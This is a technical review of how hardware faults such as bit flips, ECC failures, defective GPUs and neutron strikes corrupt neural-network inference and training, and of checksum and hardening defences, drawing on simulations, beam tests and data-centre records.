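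### Routers and the attention cache

The simple limit did much worse in a mixture-of-experts model. Each block of such a model contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a small layer, called the router, that sends each token to the experts it scores highest. In the router of Mixtral-8x7B, the limit's detection rate was only 55% of V-ABFT's.

Routers are sensitive to small errors because the order of the scores decides which experts run. Suppose two experts with scores of 1.5 and 1.4 are candidates for the last place. Flipping the top mantissa bit of 1.5 turns it into 1.0, so the token goes to the other expert, which has different weights. A limit on the size of scores can't detect the change because 1.0 is a plausible score.

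A checksum has a better chance of detecting an error in this router because the router has only eight outputs. The main term of V-ABFT's threshold grows with the square root of the number of outputs, so it is about 23 times smaller for 8 outputs than for 4,096, while the scores stay the same size. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest the small number of outputs as a possible explanation but did not test other routers. Huang and colleagues also found that a single error in a router could change the choice of expert and badly reduce performance. They add that routers hold less than 0.1% of a model's parameters, so a random memory fault rarely hits one.

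Small errors can also persist in the KV cache, which stores keys and values, the vectors that attention has computed for earlier tokens. If a fault corrupts a cached key, the model reads the wrong key for every later token. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned the cache off, so that the model recomputed all keys and values at each step, the share of SDCs fell. With the cache on, even some flips in low mantissa bits changed the text without triggering either check.

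ECC and later checksums cannot detect a key that was already wrong when the chip stored it. Huang and colleagues flipped bits directly in the cache and found average accuracy losses of only 0.23 to 0.78 percentage points on a science quiz. The effect varied widely between layers, however. In the Phi model, accuracy was 82.50% with faults in layer 8's cache and 73.33% with faults in layer 9's.

### Checking only the vulnerable layers

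Huang and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that most need a checksum. They flipped one bit per run in the weights or activations of three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters, and measured the loss of accuracy on 13 tasks. Averaged over the models, the largest losses were about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5 on tasks that require longer written answers.

Computing faults did the most harm while the model was producing its first token. Faults at that stage cut average accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, from 83.71% to 79.47%. The test format explains part of this, since the first token of a multiple-choice answer is usually the whole answer and faults in later tokens can't change it. But the pattern also held for HumanEval, a programming test, where accuracy fell from 42.43% to 38.48% with a fault in the first token and to 41.99% with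 one in a later token. On the two mathematics tasks, accuracy differed by less than a percentage point between the two stages.

Studies disagree about which layers are most vulnerable. Huang and colleagues found that the last three or four blocks were, because few later layers remain to dilute an error. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found earlier layers more vulnerable, and Chai and colleagues found that faults in the first layer of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters caused errors nearly 30% of the time. The studies used different models and kinds of fault, so an engineer can't assume that any of these results applies to an unfamiliar model.

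The studies agree more about which types of layer are sensitive. In each block, the attention step's output projection and the down-projection, which returns a temporarily widened signal to its normal width, add their results to the model's main signal. Both were especially sensitive to faults in ReaLM's tests. In Huang and colleagues' tests, faults in the last block's down-projection lowered BoolQ accuracy by about 7 points in one model and 10 in the other two.

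Huang and colleagues think that the down-projection concentrates errors when it reduces the width. Xie and colleagues instead attribute the harm to the normalisation step that comes next, which rescales all the values using their mean and spread, so one huge value distorts all the others. Xie and colleagues' explanation seems to fit both studies better, because Huang and colleagues injected computing faults into a layer's output, after any reduction in width. Faults in the widening layer do pass through the reduction, but they did the least harm.

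Huang and colleagues then put checksums only on layers that preserve or reduce the width, such as these two projections. The checks prevented 80.04% to 90.31% of the accuracy loss, depending on the model and task, while covering only 31 to 32% of the matrix-multiplication work. That share is measured in operations and may differ from the added running time.

If real faults occur in proportion to the amount of arithmetic in each layer, more than two-thirds of them would hit layers without a check. Many of those errors would be harmless, but the operator wouldn't know they had occurred. Selective checking is better suited to lasting defects. Altenbernd and colleagues note that such a defect can affect many operations in succession, so a few well-placed checks may still find it.

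### Whether to ignore small errors

Checksums are exact in integer arithmetic, so the designer is free to choose which errors to repair. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ApproxABFT*, repair only errors large enough to threaten the network's accuracy. Their method works as follows:

1. It compares the sum of all the entries with the predicted sum and accepts the result if the difference is at most T₁.
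2. If the difference is larger, it compares the row and column sums, ignoring differences below a second threshold, T₂.
3. It corrects an entry that is the only suspect in its row or column. If there are several suspects, it sets them to zero.

Ignoring small errors in the second step can leave a single large error that the checksums can repair. A search program chooses the thresholds for each layer to minimize work while still meeting a target accuracy. The full version also splits large matrices into blocks and checks each block separately if the overall check fails.

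On four image classifiers, the full version had 67.83% less computing overhead than strict ABFT and withstood bit error rates about ten times higher. Most of the saving seems to come from the blocks, because the full version had only 12.35% less overhead than a strict method that also used blocks.

Xie and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They observed that one large error and many small ones can change the overall sum equally but have very different effects. Most layers tolerated a few large errors or many small ones, but not a moderate number of medium-sized ones. The sensitive projections tolerated only small errors. ReaLM's circuit therefore counts the errors above a cut-off and repeats the multiplication if there are too many. On a logarithmic scale, the cut-off is

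b − (a − 1) log₂ D

where D is the total deviation and a (greater than 1) and b are constants fitted to the model. The larger the total deviation, the smaller the errors that count.

ReaLM is meant to save energy. Lowering a chip's voltage reduces its power use but makes some circuits too slow, which causes frequent errors. In simulations of an accelerator with 8-bit inputs and 32-bit sums, Xie and colleagues lowered the voltage from 0.9 to 0.72 volts for the layers that compute the keys in OPT-1.3B, a small language model. Without protection, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 18.54. With ReaLM, it rose by 0.29, and the layers used 23.11% less energy than with earlier methods. The largest saving for any layer type was 35.83%, but for the sensitive projections it was 2 to 3%. Xie and colleagues assumed that ECC protected the memory throughout.

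They chose the constants to allow perplexity to rise by 0.3 and accuracy to fall by 0.5%. These limits apply to averages, which can stay steady while many individual answers change. Research on rounding provides evidence that tiny errors do change answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same models with different types and numbers of GPUs and different batch sizes, always choosing the most probable token. These changes alter the order of additions, which affects the rounding. In one example, the two most probable words had probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91% in one run but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so the model chose the other word and continued differently. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest varied in bfloat16 with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or roughly three of the 30 questions, but did not vary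 in float32.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared bfloat16 with float16 on the same GPU. Depending on the model and task, 49 to 100% of prompts produced different text. With one Qwen model, 19% of the answers to a set of mathematics problems changed between right and wrong. On a programming test, the same model wrote identical text in both formats for only 26.2% of the problems, but its test result was the same for 97.6%. A change in the text therefore does not reliably indicate that the task went wrong.

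The two sides measure harm differently:

| Study | What counts as harm |
|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Fewer images classified correctly |
| Xie and colleagues | Higher perplexity or lower average accuracy |
| Huang and colleagues | Lower average accuracy |
| Chai and colleagues, Altenbernd and colleagues | Any change in the generated tokens |
| Du and colleagues | Changed tokens and changed task results, counted separately |

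The rounding studies show that small errors can matter, but not how often a small hardware fault would, because rounding affects every number in the model and a single fault may affect only one. Du and colleagues found that the text diverged where the two leading tokens had almost equal scores, so a small fault changes the text only when there is such a near-tie. In Chai and colleagues' tests, single flips in the middle bits of 32-bit registers, which include bits matching bfloat16's mantissa, changed the text in at most 1.15% of runs. An operator who already accepts that the text varies with batch size loses little from a rare fault of similar size, but an auditor who needs to reproduce a logged answer exactly may not accept the fault or the variation.

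Ignoring errors makes the most sense on a chip that makes them constantly, such as one running at reduced voltage, because repairing them all would use up the energy saved by lowering the voltage. On a data-centre GPU at normal voltage, errors are rare and repeating an occasional multiplication takes almost no extra time, so there is little reason to ignore an error that the check has already found. Even a harmless error may be an early sign of a failing chip.

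### Extreme errors in attention during training

Training usually can't recover from infinite or undefined values. In *ATTNChecker*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2024) injected such values into attention while fine-tuning four small language models. For every model and every matrix tested, one infinite value made the loss undefined in more than half of the trials, and often in all of them. A very large but finite value in the query matrix did so in 10.3 to 54.0% of trials. Once the loss is undefined, the job has to return to a checkpoint.

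An ordinary checksum can detect an infinite value but can't locate it, because the ratio of the weighted mismatch to the plain mismatch is undefined. ATTNChecker searches the affected row or column for the bad value and reconstructs it from the checksum and the other entries. In the earlier two-by-two example, if the 43 in row 2 became infinite, subtracting the remaining entry, 50, from the row check, 93, would recover it.

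ATTNChecker has to repair an error before it spreads across a whole matrix, because it can't repair that much damage efficiently. One infinite query value can corrupt a row of attention scores, and one infinite key value can corrupt a column. Softmax then spreads a corrupted column across the whole matrix. ATTNChecker therefore divides attention's six matrix multiplications into three groups, passes checksums along within each group, and checks the group's result.

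ATTNChecker detected and corrected every extreme error in tests that covered about 5,000 positions in each matrix. It added 7% to training time on average. Correcting an error added less than 10% to the time of a training step, compared with more than 200% for reloading a checkpoint and repeating the step. The checkpoint figure assumes that the job saves a checkpoint at every step, and recovery would take longer if it saved less often.

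Liang and colleagues left memory errors to ECC and did not test smaller computing errors, which can also do lasting damage in attention. To detect such errors, Xia and colleagues compute queries and keys twice. This check caught every corruption they injected directly into that computation, whether it affected 10 values or 100,000.

ATTNChecker also needs the attention scores as a separate matrix, which FlashAttention never writes to main memory. Two later designs build the checks into the fused operation. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) computes a single predicted sum for the attention output while FlashAttention hardware runs. *FT-Transformer* (2025) uses checksums for the multiplications and exponentials, and range restriction for the softmax's maximum and row sums.

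## Circuit simulations and radiation tests of GPUs

In the tests described so far, the experimenters chose which values to corrupt, and most experimenters flipped only a few bits. Engineers can instead let the hardware determine the errors, either by simulating a chip's circuits with a defect in them or by putting a real GPU in a beam of neutrons and recording what goes wrong.

### Simulated defects in a data-centre GPU

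In May 2026, Tung and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, published a simulation of a data-centre GPU whose caches and memory have ECC. They modelled the design down to its logic gates, reduced it to two multiprocessors, and held one wire at a time at 0 or 1. Each simulation ran one of 63 small programs that add numbers, multiply numbers or multiply matrices, and compared the output memory with that of a fault-free run. The simulations took over three million simulator hours and produced about 25,000 cases of silent data corruption (SDC), and 28,000 runs that hung or ended in a detected error.

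The SDC cases contained about 600 million wrong values:

| Kind of wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| An ordinary but wrong number | 48.31% |
| Infinity or NaN | 1.01% |

Infinity and NaN are rare because they need every exponent bit to be 1, and a typical value is many bit flips away from that. Tung and colleagues conclude that screening for them in software may find only a small part of SDCs. But the 1.01% is a share of values, not of cases. The average case has about 24,000 wrong values, and a single NaN among them would raise an alarm, so screening could catch well over 1% of cases.

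Zeros come mainly from defects in control logic, which can cancel an operation and leave the output memory holding the zeros it started with. In a running network, that memory might instead hold the results of an earlier calculation, so a cancelled operation could leave old but plausible numbers there.

Tung and colleagues did not test any protection, so the claims here about ECC and range restriction are inferences. ECC can't detect a cancelled write, because the old contents still match their check bits. Range restriction doesn't clip zeros, because zero is a normal value in almost every layer.

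A checksum is more likely to catch an error if the damage is widespread. In the 4,096-wide random matrices used earlier, a typical entry has a magnitude of 64 and *V-ABFT*'s practical threshold is about 1,000, so the check would miss a single zeroed entry. If a whole row becomes zero, its sum is 0, while the predicted sum typically has a magnitude of about 4,096. The check would then catch the error about four times in five, and almost always if several rows are zero. However, if the same defect also zeroes the predicted sum, the two sums match and the check passes. This is a real risk with control defects, which often corrupt a large part of a multiprocessor's output.

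Single-bit flips never made up more than 40% of the ordinary wrong numbers, whereas an earlier study of CPUs had found 72 to 98%. Flips were most common in the lowest bits and rarest in the exponent, whose circuits are simpler than the mantissa's. Many of the errors would therefore be too small for range restriction or a bfloat16 checksum to detect. Many would also be harmless, because the programs with bfloat16 inputs stored their results in 32 bits, and flips in the lower half of a result mostly disappear when a network rounds it to 16 bits.

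The errors also recurred at regular intervals, such as every 16th address for defects in tensor cores. GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, and one faulty circuit can serve several threads in each group. A checksum that repairs only one wrong entry would often be unable to correct these errors, so the routine would have to repeat the multiplication on another unit.

### Permanent faults during training

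The programs run in the gate-level simulations were too small to show what such defects do to a neural network. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with Tung's, studied the effect of these defects on training. They simulated the H100 at register-transfer level, which describes a chip as registers and the logic between them, using operations recorded from real training as input. They placed stuck-at faults in proportion to each unit's area and recorded which bits changed, by how much and in what pattern. This produced over 6,000 error signatures.

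They kept only errors that had escaped the H100's protections, including its ECC, and replayed them in 7,664 training runs of GPT-2 models with 124 or 355 million parameters. In each run, one of 16 GPUs was faulty. The rate *r* was the chance that the defect would corrupt a given training step, with *r* = 1 for a permanent fault that always shows and lower values for intermittent faults. The replay gave more weight to single-bit flips than to multi-bit patterns, which does not fit well with the gate-level results.

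Most runs ended with normal perplexity, meaning within 1% of the fault-free value of 28.54. For the smaller model, the outcomes were:

| Number format | Normal | Changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | About 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | About 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| 8-bit floating point | About 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank the 8-bit format as the most resilient because its final perplexities varied least. Their ranking does not account for crashes, which were most common in this format. An operator who worries more about failing to notice a bad model than about losing a week to a crash might still prefer it.

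The percentages depend on the fault rates chosen for the tests, so they don't predict what share of real training jobs would fail. At rates up to 0.01, final perplexity was indistinguishable from normal. Damage appeared at rates of 0.05 and above and varied widely between runs. In float16 with *r* = 1, the median perplexity was 28.58, but the worst 5% of runs exceeded 192.

Tyagi and colleagues also tested a standard safeguard that skips a training step if the loss is infinite or NaN. Skipping these steps turned many crashes into brief spikes from which the model recovered. The safeguard is more useful than the 1.01% figure suggests, because a finite error can grow into an infinite one as it passes through later layers. But the safeguard can't help when the loss stays finite. Some bfloat16 runs finished with perplexity up to about 400% above normal, and some models with near-normal perplexity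 scored worse than fault-free ones on two language tests.

Faults in weight gradients did little harm, because training averages them across GPUs and over successive steps. At matched fault rates, faults in forward-pass outputs and in the gradients that one layer passes back to the previous one caused crashes in about 60% of runs. Matrix multiplications produce most of these values, so a checksum could at least check them, but nobody has yet tested whether one detects the *LLM-PRISM* fault signatures.

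### How a neutron-beam test works

Simulation requires the chip's design, which few outsiders have, but they can test a chip in a particle beam without it. The ChipIR facility in Britain and LANSCE in the United States produce neutrons with energies similar to those of neutrons from cosmic rays. In the tests below, a GPU received up to about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with 13 per square centimetre per hour at sea level.

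The GPU runs the same program repeatedly while a computer outside the beam compares each output with the correct one. Watchdog software restarts the program if it hangs, and a remote power switch restarts the machine if that fails. The experimenters divide the number of errors by the number of neutrons received per square centimetre, then multiply by the natural neutron flux to get the expected failure rate in ordinary use. They keep errors below one per thousand runs so that two particles rarely affect the same run.

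The beam reaches schedulers, queues and other circuits that fault-injection software can't access. But it doesn't show which circuit failed, and it mainly tests transient faults, not the lasting defects studied in the two simulations. Most of the tests below come from one research group, which publishes only relative rates because the absolute ones are commercially sensitive.

### Silent errors with ECC on and off

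In *Demystifying GPU Reliability*, Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues (2021) measured error rates in small programs that do almost nothing but arithmetic. Switching ECC on or off changed these rates by less than 20%, which is direct evidence that memory ECC does not correct arithmetic faults. For larger programs on an NVIDIA K40, an older data-centre GPU, silent errors were up to 21 times as frequent without ECC.

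Image networks benefit less from ECC than these figures suggest, because they already mask many of the errors it corrects. The abstract of *Analyzing and Increasing the Reliability of Convolutional Neural Networks on GPUs* (2018) reports that, in tests on three GPU architectures, ECC greatly reduced silent errors but did not reduce the number of critical ones, which could affect safety.

A later conference summary gives figures for two object detectors on the K40. It is *Characterizing Deep Neural Networks Neutrons-Induced Error Model* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022), and it counts an error as critical if it changes the detected objects. Multiplying its silent-error rates by the critical shares gives the last column:

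| Network | ECC | Silent errors (ECC off = 100) | Critical share | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | Off | 100 | 8% | 8 |
| YOLOv1 | On | 21 | 61% | 13 |
| Faster R-CNN | Off | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | On | 13.6 | 25% | 3.4 |

Critical errors rose for one network and fell for the other. Limited beam time restricts how many errors a test can collect, so both changes may be statistical noise. The longer version of the study, *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022), gives the silent-error figures as reductions *by* 21% and 13.6%. This wording is probably a mistake, since it would mean that ECC multiplied critical errors by six in YOLOv1 and by four in Faster R-CNN.

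The critical share is high because of the shape of the errors. In beam tests of matrix multiplication, faults in registers and caches usually corrupted one entry, row or column of the product. ECC removes these errors. Faults in scheduling or synchronisation can corrupt a rectangular block, which is more likely to change what the network detects, and ECC does not protect against them. A two-sided checksum can detect such a block, but the simple version generally can't repair it.

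These results are a serious argument against relying on ECC alone, but a weaker one for turning it off. In the K40 tests, the experimenters aimed the beam at the processor and away from the main memory, so they measured the effect of ECC only on registers and caches, where a wrong value is soon overwritten. They didn't measure what happens when a weight in main memory stays wrong for every input.

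The beam results also cast doubt on injection tests that use only single-bit flips. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected a mixture of errors into YOLOv3, including random values or zeros in all 32 threads of a warp. In 32-bit arithmetic, the mixture caused critical errors 8.66 times as often as single flips did, and the share of errors that were critical was close to that in the beam tests. Zeroing one result in each thread of a warp changed the network's output in only 4.0% of injections, but the simulated control defects often zeroed far more than 32 values.

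### Why ECC can raise the crash rate

Several beam tests support the claim that ECC makes crashes more frequent, but the size of the effect varies greatly:

| GPU | Program | Crash rate with ECC on, compared with off |
|---|---|---|
| K40 | Three image networks | Up to 1.3 times |
| K40 | Average over several programs | Within about 20% |
| K40 | Worst cases in a wider set of programs | Up to 5 times |
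| Volta generation | Average over several programs | 4.2 times |
| RTX A2000 | An image classifier | 3.13 times |
| RTX A2000 | A hardened version of the classifier | 2.19 times |

The cause is double-error detection in SEC-DED, which stops the program even though the hardware cannot determine whether the wrong value would affect the output. Without ECC, the program would continue, and a neural network might well still give the right answer.

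ECC prevents other crashes. Fernandes dos Santos, Malde and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs*, used the GPU's error codes to trace the causes of crashes. Without ECC, most crashes came from illegal memory addresses, often because a particle had corrupted a stored address. With ECC, illegal addresses caused less than 8% of crashes on the K40 and less than 2% on the Volta GPUs, but execution instead stopped when ECC detected errors it could not correct.

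The Volta figure of 4.2 is a poor guide to normal use. Volta's main memory sits so close to the processor that the beam hit both, and the experimenters report that transient, intermittent and permanent errors combined in that memory to make double errors very likely. When ECC was off, their programs kept three copies of data in main memory and took a vote among them. They also ran different programs with ECC on and off. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of ECC.

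The RTX A2000 test gives clearer evidence because it kept main memory out of the beam. With ECC on, an average of 73.37% of crashes were stops triggered by double errors. If that share applies to both versions of the classifier, ECC reduced other crashes by about 17% in the ordinary version and 42% in the hardened one, but it added more stops than the number of other crashes it prevented.

Injection software would have missed most of this. In *Demystifying GPU Reliability*, predictions based on injection were usually within a factor of five of the silent-error rate measured in the beam, but they underestimated crashes by orders of magnitude.

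Whether stopping is better than risking a wrong answer depends on the use. Rech, a member of the group, argues in lecture slides that a crash is at least noticeable, so the system can deal with it. A chatbot's operator can restart the server, but a car that has to process 20 to 80 images per second may miss several while its GPU restarts. Whether an error stops the program also depends partly on the software. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues suggest that programs could use the GPU's error reports to fetch the data again instead of crashing. This would especially suit weights, because a clean copy usually exists elsewhere.

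### Checksums and hardened networks in the beam

The 2018 article also covers two protections against the errors that ECC leaves. According to its abstract, matrix checksums can correct more than 87% of critical errors, and redesigned max-pooling layers, which normally pass on the largest value in each small patch of an image, can detect up to 98%. Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025), from the same group, give lower figures in a later paper, *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*: 60% for the same checksums and 85.90% for the pooling layers. They put the added running time at 57% and 0.1%, respectively. The 2018 abstract may give the best cases, but neither paper's figures show that checksums catch nearly all errors.

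In *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (2020), NVIDIA researchers tested checksums for convolutions at both beam facilities. The 2025 paper lists the checksums' coverage as 87.50% and their added time as 23%. The researchers set every input to 1, so the sums were small whole numbers that floating point can represent exactly. Rounding could hide few errors in such sums, and coverage might be lower with real activations.

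The main subject of the 2025 paper is DieHardNet, a hardened version of the image classifier ResNet44. It combines four changes:

- Its activation function caps values at 6.
- The cap comes before the normalisation step, so one huge value can't distort the others.
- Training includes deliberately corrupted blocks of values, modelled on errors seen in beams.
- A filter removes NaN values.

Without faults, the modified network was 91.31% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, compared with 92.23% for the ordinary network. The modified network has to be trained from scratch, so an owner can't add these changes to a model that is already trained.

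When Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected faults into GPU instructions, critical errors fell from 10.65% of injections to 0.10%, a factor of about 100. The improvement in the beam was much smaller:

| Test | Critical errors in the ordinary network, relative to DieHardNet |
|---|---|
| Injected instruction faults | About 106 times |
| Quadro P2000, which has no ECC | 3.53 times |
| RTX A2000, ECC off | 1.19 times |
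| RTX A2000, ECC on | 2.7 times |

With ECC on, hardening removed about 63% of the critical errors seen in the ordinary network on the same GPU. The paper's comparison with other methods lists DieHardNet's coverage as 93.22%, but that number is the gap between critical and harmless errors within DieHardNet.

On the A2000 without ECC, hardening removed only about 16% of critical errors. The reason may be one the experimenters gave for a related result: the NaN filter uses 16.4% more registers, which are additional unprotected targets without ECC. With ECC off, harmless silent errors were 34.52% more frequent in DieHardNet than in the ordinary network. Turning ECC on cut them by 77.45%, and DieHardNet with ECC had the lowest critical-error rate of the four combinations tested on that GPU.

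## Records from data centres and tests on defective machines

Beam tests reveal little about lasting defects, some of which appear only after a chip has worked for months. Much of the evidence on these defects comes from companies that train large language models. They track hardware failures closely because one bad GPU can stop a job that uses thousands.

### Interruptions in two of Meta's training runs

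*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, while Meta was training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, give a similar list for another Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. These are the causes that matter most here:

| Recorded cause | Llama 3 run | 32,000-GPU run |
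|---|---|---|
| Main GPU memory (HBM3) | 72 | 155 |
| Memory on the GPU chip itself | 19 | 8 |
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 50 |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 37 |
| Software bug | 54 | 48 |
| All unexpected interruptions | 419 | 678 |

Main-memory errors stopped Meta's Llama 3 training job once every 18 hours on average. Meta attributed 1.4% of all interruptions, or one every nine days, to silent corruption. Google's engineers similarly expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023), the company's report on the first Gemini models.

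The counts for memory and arithmetic are both too low by unknown amounts, so they don't show that memory goes wrong 12 times as often as arithmetic. Ko and colleagues attribute the 72 memory failures to uncorrectable errors, which ECC reports as soon as it finds them. A silent error enters the table only if somebody notices it and traces it to the hardware. The memory count leaves out the errors that ECC corrected, because they never stopped the job.

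In the 32,000-GPU run the ratio was about 4 to 1. Part of the difference may be that Salpekar and colleagues count other numerical failures, such as undefined values, together with silent corruption. They traced all 37 interruptions to just seven servers, and finding the causes took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. A range check on the weights would have caught that error, but smaller ones could easily have gone unrecorded.

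The table still strongly supports using ECC. Without ECC, many of the 72 memory errors, along with the errors it corrected, would probably have put wrong values into the training run with no warning.

### Memory error rates across fleets

Ko and colleagues compare two fleets whose memory had no on-die ECC, so the raw errors were visible. In ByteDance's 100,000 servers, each DDR4 memory device averaged 0.07 errors a month over eight months. In 15,000 Huawei accelerators, each HBM2 device averaged 35 a month over two years, 500 times as many.

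The comparison isn't controlled, because the two fleets did different work on different machines. One permanent fault can produce many errors if the processor keeps reading the same cell. HBM delivers data much faster than DDR4, so the same kind of defect can generate more errors in a month. A few bad devices can also raise an average considerably. The ratio of faults could therefore be much smaller than the ratio of errors, which is 500.

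HBM3's on-die ECC corrects many errors before data leaves the memory. Ko and colleagues estimate that failures fell from 5,600 per billion device-hours with HBM2 to 90 in the Llama 3 run, although they warn that the records behind the two figures measure different things. Even at the lower rate, a job on thousands of GPUs will have an uncorrectable error within days.

### Chips that compute wrongly

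About 5,000 of every million processors in Google's data centres have defects that factory tests missed, according to Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*. The industry expects 500 or fewer. Roughly 1,000 per million cause silent corruption, which agrees with Meta's estimate of one per thousand. Across 11 hardware platforms, the number ranged from 318 to 1,857. Mitra and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds because their tests cannot trigger every defect.

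A defective chip can work correctly for weeks at a time. Google checked thousands of training jobs for wrong outputs during 1% of their running time. On accelerators known to be defective, the median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. If the same rates applied to Llama 3's 16,384 GPUs, about 16 would be defective and would produce about 20 wrong outputs in 54 days, whereas Meta recorded six interruptions from such errors in that time. The comparison is crude, because Google's accelerators are not H100s, a few chips may be much worse than the median, and many wrong outputs do no visible harm. But it suggests that counting only interruptions misses many wrong outputs.

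Most defective machines also pass the tests done before deployment. On one widely used server platform, those tests found 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually identified. Later testing found 29%, monitoring for crashes and other suspicious events found 49%, and checks inside important software found the remaining 10%. Meta reports that its monitoring system, Hardware Sentinel, outperforms testing-based methods by 41%.

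Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 GPUs that had silently corrupted data at ByteDance. Standard stress tests missed over 60% of such GPUs. A quarter of the cases appeared in testing before deployment, and 40% appeared only after about a year of use, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to ageing circuits. They found no correlation between a GPU's count of ECC errors and its silent errors, so an operator can't use the ECC log to pick out GPUs that calculate wrongly. ECC did allow the researchers to rule out memory as the source of the silent errors.

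The faults first appeared in many kinds of operation:

| Operation where the first error appeared | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix multiplication | 4 |
| Mixture-of-experts routine | 4 |
| FlashAttention | 3 |
| Normalisation | 2 |
| Averaging | 2 |
| Scattering values to new positions | 2 |
| Other routines | 6 |

Some of the other routines probably also multiply matrices, but checksums on just the ordinary multiplications would have covered only 4 of the 23 first errors. Zheng and colleagues then took four GPUs with multiplication faults and tested them in several number formats. All four gave correct results in bfloat16 and float16 on their tensor cores. Three failed in float32 on the general-purpose arithmetic units, perhaps because circuits for higher precision are larger and so have more places for a defect. Four GPUs are too few to show that bfloat16 multiplication is safe.

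Silent faults can also look like software bugs. In one case, a GPU miscounted how many tokens were going to each expert in a mixture-of-experts model. The program reserved the wrong amount of memory and later crashed with a shape-mismatch error at a line of code that was correct. Matrix checksums and activation limits don't cover token counts. Some of the interruptions that companies record as software bugs may therefore be hardware faults.

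### Fifteen machines withdrawn for silent corruption

Fleet records usually start from a failure and trace it back to a machine. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, by researchers at Harvard and Amazon, instead starts with machines already known to be defective. A cloud provider gave the researchers access to 15 machines that had failed its tests because they silently computed wrong results. Some had passed the same tests earlier and failed only after a period of training work.

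Ma and colleagues paired each faulty machine with a healthy one and trained identical models on both. Their compiler fixed the order of instructions, so healthy machines produced bit-for-bit identical results and any difference within a pair came from the faulty machine. They measured the damage in three ways.

First, they compared the two machines' results after each attention and feed-forward step, then overwrote the faulty machine's values with the correct ones so that errors could not build up. Twelve machines made errors in this test, often in bursts separated by long error-free periods. Second, they let errors build up within a training step and compared the gradients, but reset the weights after every step. The size of the gradient error, as a share of the true gradient, never exceeded 5.1%. Third, they stopped correcting the faulty machines altogether. The table gives results for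 six of them, with accuracy after fine-tuning on CosmosQA, a multiple-choice reading test:

| Machine | Wrong values in attention's forward pass | Largest gradient error | Accuracy on CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | None | 90.79% |
| 11 | 1 in 35 | 5.1% | 90.61% |
| 10 | 1 in 210 | 1.0% | 89.97% |
| 1 | 1 in 65,000 | 3.7% | 90.53% |
| 6 | 1 in 580 million | 0.4% | 0% |
| 14 | 1 in 15 billion | 3.7% | 89.74% |
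| 3 | None | Almost none | 90.77% |

The machine with the most errors produced a model about as good as the healthy machine's, while a machine with very few errors produced a useless one. On machine 6, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, too late to recover. The loss on machines 4 and 7 jumped similarly in the middle of fine-tuning but recovered. A model fine-tuned on machine 6 also scored zero on RACE, another reading test, so 2 of the 90 fine-tuned models were useless. A score of zero is worse than guessing, which suggests that these models no longer produced valid answers.

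When the defective machines trained a new model for 2,500 steps, their loss stayed almost identical to that of the healthy machines, but their weights drifted steadily away from the correct ones. Machine 13 matched its healthy partner exactly until about step 450, then drifted too. Most machines drifted at similar speeds, even though their error rates differed enormously. Ma and colleagues infer that an error only pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface determines how fast the paths separate.

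Drift in the weights alone isn't evidence of harm, since training on the same data in a different order also produces different weights. On CosmosQA, reshuffling the data changed 6.7% of a healthy machine's answers. Most faulty machines changed between 3.3% and 6.2%, and the rest, apart from machine 6, changed none. But on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, six faulty machines changed more answers than reshuffling did.

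Each model in these tests ran entirely on one faulty machine. In a large job, healthy machines would dilute the faulty machine's gradients, so the effects would probably be weaker. But a large job runs for far more than 2,500 steps, which leaves more time for a damaging jump in the loss. An operator who watched only the loss would have noticed nothing wrong with machine 10, which was making errors throughout.

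### The checksum test on the faulty machines

Ma and colleagues also added matrix checksums to every linear layer of a smaller model and trained it on the faulty machines in float32, where the classical threshold is valid. Khosla summarises the result as a failure on 14 of the 15 machines. Khosla's own checksum missed about a quarter of injected exponent flips.

The appendix describes the test a little more cautiously, reporting frequent checksum alarms only on machine 14 and "little to no errors" on the others. It gives the rate of alarms but not the number of errors that occurred in the same run. Three of the machines had made no errors in the earlier comparison of attention and feed-forward steps, and they may have made none here either. The test shows that the checksums gave little warning of hardware known to be defective, but not what share of errors they missed.

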